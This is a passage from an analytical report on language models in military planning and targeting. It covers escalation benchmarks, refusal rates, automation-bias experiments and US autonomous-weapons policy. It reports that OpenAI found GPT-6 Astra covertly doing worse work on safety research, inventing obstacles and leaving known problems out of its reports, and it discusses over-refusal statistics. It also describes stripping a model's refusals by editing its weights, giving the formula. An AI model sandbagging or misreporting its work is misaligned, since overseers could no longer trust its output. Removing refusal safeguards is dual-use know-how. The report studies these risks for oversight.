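In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked models single questions. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which supplies planning agents for Thunderforge. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. Software filled in real countries and extra sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times at temperature 1, choosing from a fixed list of answers whose order changed every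 time.

In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Recommendations to use the weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers.

That looks much calmer than Payne's games, partly because a game gives a model many chances. A 2 per cent chance on each turn would produce nuclear use in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games:

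1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

Payne's models used tactical weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of theirs, so repetition can't explain the whole difference. The rivalry, the territory at stake and the memory of earlier moves probably explain much of the rest.

The answers also varied from run to run. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. Based on the published figures, an officer who asked the same question twice would get different answers about a third of the time. Many of these differences were modest, such as threatening conventional force instead of using it. But on 24 per cent of prompts, a model's five answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one.

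A planning tool could reduce this problem by running each prompt several times and showing the officer the range of answers. This would help most with DeepSeek's model, because 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts that produced non-nuclear answers in other runs. But consistent answers aren't necessarily restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the crisis scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

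The country a model advised affected how often it recommended nuclear use more than the wording did. Averaged over all eight models, nuclear recommendations made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. Sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other models.

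The study has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format is narrow. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of crisis answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. Such answers are closer to what a planner would write. The researchers want any system in use to be tested separately, with its own instructions, documents and tools. Nobody has published such a test of the language model in Maven.

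### When the model won't answer

A model can also fail a commander by refusing a request, and the Pentagon cited refusals in court when it defended its exclusion of Anthropic. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI measured refusals with 221 questions from Army veterans, one of whom had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. They tested 31 public models and three of their own.

| Model | Answered | Refused |
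|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, before removal of refusals | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, after removal | 69.5% | 29.0% |

(The remaining replies were mostly evasive or blank.)

The veterans' task was to write realistic, common questions that a model might consider unsafe, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a model would refuse an ordinary office user. Refusals were much rarer in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested models on military rules with around 500 questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 per cent of them. If one question in 20 at a headquarters resembled the veterans' and the rest resembled those in ARMOR, DeepSeek R1 would refuse about 2.5 per cent overall. The refusals in ARMOR tended to be on questions where a soldier might most need the rule,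 such as when troops may open fire and how they should treat detainees.

GPT-5.2 refused nearly all the veterans' questions, but models, including GPT-5.2, very rarely refused to recommend an option in the nuclear benchmark. Frequent refusals therefore don't show that a model is cautious about force. GPT-5.2 seems to have been trained to respond more to the subject and wording of a request than to the harm at stake. Unlike a question about explosives, a question about grand strategy looks more like an essay topic than like the requests that suppliers train models to decline.

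EdgeRunner removed its model's refusals by editing the weights. The researchers ran harmful and harmless prompts through the model and took the average difference between its internal signals on the two sets. That difference is a direction, r, which they scaled to length one and subtracted from the weight matrices W that write to the model's main internal signal:

W′ = W − r rᵀW

This edit limited how strongly the model could add that signal. Its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. EdgeRunner's larger model, built on a Mistral model, answered 63.7 per cent of the questions, so the choice of starting model can matter nearly as much as the edit.

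### Who holds the settings

Some refusals don't come from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three sources: a supplier's classifier that stops the request, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on the finished answer. On one civilian test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of requests to Anthropic's Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2 per cent, so the classifier caused almost three-quarters of the apparent refusals.

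If the military moved that model to a network where no classifier could block it, most of those refusals would disappear without anyone retraining the model. Similarly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8 per cent of the veterans' questions, a result FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to filters outside the model.

Even an ordinary setting such as reasoning can change how often a model answers. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1 per cent of the veterans' questions with reasoning turned off and 16.6 per cent with it on. A headquarters that used the model with one setting would therefore see very different behaviour from what a tester had measured with the other.

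Who controls these settings depends on how the model is hosted. On the military's own servers, any unit with the right password can change them. An officer who thought a planning tool was too cautious could delete the sentence about de-escalation from its settings.

Changing a model's instructions, temperature, reasoning setting, filters or tools would leave its weights the same, so a check that the approved model file was still in place would not detect the change. To keep a test result valid, a military would have to freeze and record all of these settings along with the weights, and repeat the test when any of them changed.

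### Doing less work without saying so

When a model openly refuses, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on AI safety research without mentioning it. The tasks had nothing to do with the military.

OpenAI's staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, its account of the study, that one researcher's project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

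To measure the effect, OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden scoring items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

| Cases left in the comparison | Gap between the two versions |
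|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated plans to hold back secretly | 4.7 |
| Also without any ethical doubt in the model's reasoning | 0.75 |

The gap nearly disappears in the last row, which suggests a connection with ethical doubt, although OpenAI did not establish the cause. It found no sign that the model was sabotaging safety research as a strategy. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the study as saying that the model's reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do less.

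A model has at least as many reasons for ethical doubt about targeting as about safety research. If the same thing happened in targeting, a planner might receive poor options and conclude that no better ones existed. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a military could test for it by adapting OpenAI's method. It could give a model the same routing problems twice, described once as delivering flood relief and once as delivering munitions, and compare the quality of the answers. The test would need roughly 500 independently scored items in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one OpenAI found.

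Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50 per cent wider. A cautious commander would naturally put such an instruction in a planning tool's prompt. Instructions to show restraint, like the one that worked well in the escalation game, may therefore reduce quality in a way the game could not measure.

The reporting problem seems to persist in OpenAI's next models. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. In a damage assessment, such a model might not mention that half of the drone video would not open.

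### Guessing

Models can also supply an answer when they should admit that they don't know one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

The firm's October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 50 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent.

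A low guessing rate doesn't mean a model knows more. The next table shows what the firm's October scores imply for 100 questions. The figures for Opus are calculated from its overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 5 | about 37 | 7% |
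| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | about 50 | 4% |

An analyst who can check every answer might prefer Opus, which answers the most questions correctly, but Argon would be safer for one with no time to check, even though it leaves half the questions unanswered.

These rates don't carry over directly to intelligence summaries, because the test has a model answer from memory, whereas an analyst's software gives it documents to read. The danger is greatest when the documents leave something out. If the reports on a suspected missile launcher never name the unit that operates it, a model that tends to guess may add the unit most often associated with that type of launcher. The summary will present that guess in the same tone as the facts from the file, and an officer could then plan around the unit's usual tactics.

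A new version of a model can guess more or less often than the one before. Artificial Analysis reported in September that, on an earlier edition of the test, the guessing rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Google's rate rose between Argon and Carbon. Intelligence staff who had learned how far to trust one version would have to learn again after each update.

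Integrators can limit guessing by having the model cite a source report for every statement and using a separate program to remove any uncited statement. The program could confirm that the cited report exists, but a person or another model would still have to check that the report supports the statement. These steps would not restore a report that the model left out of the summary.

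## How well do people check what a language model recommends?

A person who approves a strike is supposed to notice when a model has guessed a unit name or left out a report. In experiments, people catch many of a machine's mistakes and sometimes distrust it when it is right. They do much worse when a wrong answer comes with what looks like good evidence, and an officer reading a model's summary will often be in that position.

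### Why an approval can add little

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Mysyshyn argued that the person pressing the button may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

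Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as a planner who accepts a model's labelling of a lorry as a missile launcher. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning, such as a planner who never asks about families at the brickworks because the summary didn't mention any. Most experiments measure only errors of commission, which are easier to stage.

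Language models may make both kinds more likely because they write well. Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. That is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, found no study that directly tested the effect of fluent language. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a related study by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which explanations made doctors agree with a diagnosis more often, although some of the explanations contained errors.

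A reviewer who doubts a summary will often check it against the database the model searched. If the record there is out of date, as it was before the Minab strike, the summary will match it and pass the check.

The reviewer also sees only what the software recommends. War on the Rocks argues that AI-generated target lists can narrow a decision so much that the reviewer is never shown other targets or the option of not striking.

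### Experiments with soldiers

The largest experiment on military advice used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice, deliberately making some of it wrong, and used no language model.

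People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people who knew a little and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But participants had got only 53 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice.

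In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. On the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent.

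Those percentages understate the risk, because they appear to count every trial with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. The cadets still did better, perhaps because of their training. The comparison is imperfect because the public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and the cadets took it in 2025.

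Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and they treat this as a sign of distrust. That figure is probably far too high. If the AI advice was correct in half of the cadets' 516 trials with such advice, the 229 trials counted as rejections would be almost nine-tenths of the trials with correct advice. In many of those 229, the cadet had presumably already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

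The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when they were told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told that testing was still under way. That is sensible if the description is accurate. But the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, as Kane and Chaudhry note, calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. That leaves little time for extensive testing.

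A larger military study found distrust of AI, although many critics had expected blind faith. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving participants more detail removed the difference. The researchers describe the tool as a decision-support system, not a language model.

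The preference for a human adviser is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. It is weaker evidence of how well they check recommendations, because preferring a human adviser is different from spotting a bad recommendation. According to the abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier 2026), explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations". They also made participants more willing to approve the software's strikes, which is an improvement only if those strikes were sound.

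Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers in Australia to protect a patrol with a simulated remote-controlled gun (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, sometimes armed and sometimes carrying a phone or a camera. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether officers shot the right people, though a sample this small could have missed a moderate effect.

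The officers knew that the labels might be wrong, and they could look at the stranger's hands for themselves. A lawyer reading a model's account of 40 intelligence reports does not see the evidence directly.

### Experiments with language models

The best evidence on how well people check a language model's recommendations comes from studies of doctors. Like targeting staff, doctors are trained professionals who make serious decisions from written files, though doctors can usually examine the patient as well.

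*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

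Doctors given advice without the planted errors scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given advice with them scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is averaged over all six cases, and only three had errors. If those three accounted for all the harm, the doctors did about 28 points worse on them. They had 75 minutes for the six cases, or 12.5 minutes per case, and were free to ignore the advice.

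Citations might help, since a reader can follow them back to the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each doctor answered a question, saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. After seeing the model's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

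The next table covers the cases where the doctor and the model disagreed and one of them was right.

| Did a source seem to support the model? | Model right: doctor adopted its answer | Model wrong: doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors resisted almost all the wrong answers that lacked support but gave in to most of those that seemed to have it. The numbers in the right-hand column are small, and the supported wrong answers may have come from harder questions. Still, the result is a reason for caution about trying to make a targeting tool safer by having it cite a report for each statement, because a real report that seems to confirm a false claim may be more dangerous than no report.

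Clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya used a language model in their ordinary work, and a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 of their records. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that the model made harmful recommendations in 115 of these records, and that the harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of them (58 per cent). The clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent of cases, so they also ignored a lot of good advice.

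People may check advice less carefully after a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced. The suggestions were scripted and did not come from a language model.

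Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the same pattern more generally, with people missing more errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better model may therefore improve results by less than the drop in its error rate. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers catch 30, leaving 20. If a new version makes 20 mistakes, but reviewers check less carefully and catch only four, 16 remain.

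### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of weak review in war comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, gives a figure of more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. Many operators reportedly approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, according to the same passage. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

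The Israeli military denied the main claims. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Press accounts described software that rated how likely people were to be militants, and none described a language model.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. They write, relying on a later *Washington Post* investigation, that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human decision was choosing that level. A commander who lowers the threshold can add thousands of names to a list at once, and the person who later reviews one name has no say in where the threshold is set.

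The 20-second figure is therefore a poor guide to how armies generally review targets. But the Israeli experiment doesn't disprove it, because people in an experiment know someone is watching and don't have thousands of other names to review.

### The time budget

Mark Montgomery, the retired admiral, gave CBS News an estimate of the workload in the Iran war. He said the US military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. The time available for each one is simple to calculate:

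minutes per target = reviewers × hours each × 60 ÷ targets per day

The staffing figures below are illustrative because the real ones are not public. They assume that every reviewer spends ten hours reviewing without a break. The last column uses a much higher rate, 5,000 targets in a day, which Kane and Chaudhry take from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven.

| Reviewers | Minutes each at 1,000 targets a day | Minutes each at 5,000 a day |
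|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 30 | 6 |
| 100 | 60 | 12 |

The row for 20 reviewers roughly matches the Army's Maven cell, which has about that many people. Replacing a much larger staff with a cell that size saves labour, but it also removes people who might have noticed something wrong.

At 250 words a minute, a person can read 1,500 words in six minutes and 7,500 in 30. A 24,000-word file would take 96 minutes, so even the better-staffed team would be reading summaries of the longer files. If an analyst, a planner, a lawyer and a commander's deputy must all look at every target, 50 people divided equally among the four jobs have only 7.5 minutes each per target.

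Staff vet many targets long before the day of the strike, and they can spend more time on some than on others. With ten hours each, 50 reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of 800 simple targets and 110 minutes on each of the other 200. But somebody has to decide which targets are simple, and if they are sorted by the model's own confidence, reviewers will spend the least time on its most confident mistakes.

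Time pressure also changes how people use advice. The opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would accept a wrong answer instead of overriding it, an increase that would turn an even chance into three in four.

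### Testing the remedies

A second source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Two language models given the same outdated record will probably give the same answer. NDTV reports that several targeting experts want software to compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. A map that showed a school inside a supposed military compound would give a reviewer a reason to stop. Public maps are often wrong or out of date too, especially in a war, but their mistakes are less likely to match those in the military's own files.

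Militaries could require reviewers to write down why they approved a target and which original reports they opened. There is little direct evidence that this improves decisions. But Kahn and colleagues, citing Romeo and Conti's 2025 review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, write that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. A blank box for reasons may do neither, because the reviewer can have the language model fill it in. The record will then contain a well-written reason that nobody thought of. A more useful rule would require reviewers to read two or three original reports and note their own view before seeing the recommendation. That takes time, and reviewers still wouldn't see any report that the search missed.

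Researchers plant errors to measure how well people check, and a headquarters could do the same. Airport security already adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose software added 20 false targets with known faults to each day's 1,000. If reviewers caught 14, they would have caught 70 per cent that day, but their true rate could be from about 46 to 88 per cent. After a week of similar results, the range would narrow to between 62 and 77 per cent. Reviewers would have 2 per cent more work, and commanders would learn whether review gets worse late in a shift or after a model update.

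Planted errors are mainly a way to measure how well people check a model's recommendations. It is less certain that they also make reviewers more alert, and staff may learn to recognise crude fakes. A separate program would also have to guarantee that no false target could ever reach a weapon.

A commander can cap the number of targets each reviewer handles, which leaves more time for each one. Time alone is not enough, since trained doctors in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes a case and still accepted planted errors. A cap would also restrain attacks on lawful targets. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that armies used to leave many lawful targets alone partly because they could not find or process them all. Faster software removes that limit, even if every target is lawful. In their illustration, a human-led process finds a hundred targets in a year, while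 an AI system produces 50 a day. But under a cap, a mobile launcher may leave before anyone reviews it, so a practical cap would need an exception for immediate threats, and staff at a busy headquarters would be tempted to use that exception often.

**Showing uncertainty** is the remedy with the best direct evidence for language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of them. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9 points).

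The trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, and part of the benefit may have come from using three other models. A green light could also be risky. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI seemed confident. They conclude that the best policy for that task is to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people. In targeting, that policy would remove human review from the confident cases, where an error could kill someone. It would be safer to give uncertain cases extra time and to check a random sample of the confident ones just as thoroughly.

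### How people do on their own

Defenders of these tools reply that people without them make terrible mistakes too. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a US Army Ranger platoon 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. The error there did not involve a language model, and exhausted people will keep making such errors.

Distrusting a machine can also be fatal. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Patriot missile system is an example of too much trust. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people and involved both failures in the system's tracking and identification and an organisational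 habit of defaulting to its automatic settings.

The medical comparisons mostly favour using the model. In the dermatology study, it corrected almost five answers for every one it made wrong. In Kenya, it fully removed a risk from the clinician's first notes in 118 cases, while the 67 harmful recommendations reached the final record. Military planning may be similar, since people working alone produced viable plans only about half the time in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment.

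These comparisons are better evidence for giving people a language model than for relying on people to check one. *AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials in which doctors working with a model did not automatically do better than the model alone. In one trial, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better than doctors without it, but took longer. On tasks like these, a human reviewer may add little to average accuracy.

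An average is also a poor measure for targeting, because some errors matter far more than others. A tool that corrects five poor munition choices but adds one attack on a shelter still improves the average. The doctors in the medical cases also had the important facts in front of them. In war, the most important fact may be missing from every file the model can search, and only a reviewer who calls the unit on the ground might learn it.

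### What hosting changes

The number of targets and the number of staff determine how long a reviewer has to check each recommendation, and commanders control both. Moving a language model from a supplier's cloud to a military server does not give the reviewer more time.

Where the model runs has more effect on whether anyone can tell how well reviewers are doing. A useful log would record which version of the model made the recommendation, which reports it used, whether the reviewer opened them, how long the reviewer spent and whether anything changed as a result. Much of this information is likely to be in the integrator's software, not the model's log. A military that runs both the model and that software can also plant errors to test reviewers without asking a supplier. In a supplier's cloud, it would need a contract that gives it the right to do so.

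A military that owns its servers may still not keep or study the records. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an article by a campaigner, reports that the Pentagon was asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed civilians and said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Measuring how well people check recommendations also requires knowing how strikes turned out. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended and that a senior steering committee on the subject had stopped meeting. CSET proposes that each unit have an officer who documents system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report other mishaps.

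Running a model on a field server can weaken review, because an officer without a network connection can't consult a current public map or another supplier's model. The traffic lights in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1 needed three extra models. Three models with 70 billion parameters each, stored at 4 bits per parameter, would need 105 GB of memory for the parameters alone, which is more than many field machines have. The officer would be left with one model, the files the unit had loaded before it lost contact, and perhaps a colleague who had read the same summary.

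## What do the rules require of human control?

Both the law of war and American policy require people to make certain judgements before an attack. But the law sets no minimum time for checking a target, and no American rule forbids a weapon that picks its own targets. The requirements depend mostly on what a system does, so moving a language model from a data centre to a drone matters less than letting the model choose the target.

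### The law of war

Attackers have the same basic duties whether a person or a program found the target. Distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less harmful weapon and calling off the attack if new facts make it unlawful. These duties already apply to autonomous weapons, even though no treaty deals specifically with them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

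At the brickworks, image software can help with distinction by recognising a launcher. Proportionality is harder to hand over to software, because the value of destroying the launcher depends on the rest of the campaign. If the launcher is about to fire at a crowded city, an attack may be lawful despite some risk to the families in the office. If its crew has abandoned it, almost any risk to the families would be too much. The UN human rights office has raised concerns about whether machines can make such assessments.

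The duty to take "feasible" precautions depends on the circumstances. A staff with two hours and a drone overhead has to check more than a crew under fire. Language models could raise the standard, because if software can search every informant's report in seconds, a staff will find it harder to argue that looking for displaced families was not feasible.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified it, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews when the department buys or modifies a weapon with autonomy. If a model on board a drone picks targets, a new version of the model could count as a modification.

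The Pentagon is trying to speed up some of these reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the order, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of getting the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not get an extensive review. Ten days may be plenty for a familiar gun on a new mount, but it is a short time to work out how a trained model tells a hostile drone from a delivery drone.

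### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A weapon that can select its own targets is autonomous, even if someone supervises it.

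Whether a drone counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on whether its operator has selected a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. If an operator sends a drone after three launchers seen on a particular road, the drone is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself and controls when it fires. If the operator sends it after any launcher of that type, it is autonomous.

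The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines or systems "that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion seems to leave out most of the language models described in earlier sections, including those that summarise intelligence or rank targets. But semi-autonomous weapons can include software that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks the ones already selected. The same ranking program might therefore need testing under the directive if it came with a drone, but not if it ran in a separate planning tool.

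The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which covers a weapon and the related equipment, services and people needed for self-sufficiency. This suggests that software is part of the weapon system if the weapon cannot attack without it. If a drone cannot attack until a model in a data centre names a target, the model is probably part of the weapon system. A ranking program used with a bomber probably is not, because the bomber can attack without it.

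CSIS argues for treating a software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing categories should be updated instead, and that how a unit uses a weapon matters as well as what the weapon can technically do. Both proposals address the same weakness in the policy, which puts most of its checks on the machine that fires and few on the software that suggests where to fire.

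### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. "Appropriate" is a flexible term, according to a 2018 government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The standard requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

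Even officers responsible for such weapons have misunderstood this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on counter-drone weapons, as saying in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS says Pelini "is simply wrong" about the policy.

The Pentagon still encourages the misunderstanding. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong as "in the loop" is usually understood, because the directive defines weapons that attack without further human intervention and sets out how officials can approve them. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to switch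 the weapon on, but that would also be true of a drone that then chooses its own target.

A flexible standard is useful when a ship's crew has only seconds to stop an incoming missile and can't approve each shot. A rule that required them to would make the ship easier to sink. But officials can call almost any arrangement appropriate, so the standard does little by itself to stop a weapon that leaves people with too little to decide. Human Rights Watch considers the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security problems of autonomous weapons.

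### Testing and approval

Some of the testing rules fit language models badly. The technology and data sources in a weapon must be transparent to the relevant staff, who must be able to audit and explain them. Software can log all of a model's inputs and outputs, but engineers still can't fully explain why a particular prompt led to a particular target. The Pentagon's AI principles, which are part of the directive, also call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for tests within those uses. A general-purpose model would have to be limited to a narrow task before testers could meet that requirement.

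Testing continues after a weapon enters service. Software changes require rechecking that critical safety features work, and staff must monitor for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. The directive accepts some risk, because it defines reducing failures as lowering unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under-secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, joined by the under-secretary for research before development and the under-secretary for acquisition before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the design takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, tests must also have shown that engineers can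 reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Some weapons do not need these senior approvals, though the other rules still apply to them.

| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | A missile sent at a ship that an operator selected |
| Supervised weapons that defend bases with people, or crewed vehicles, against urgent or massed attacks | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles |
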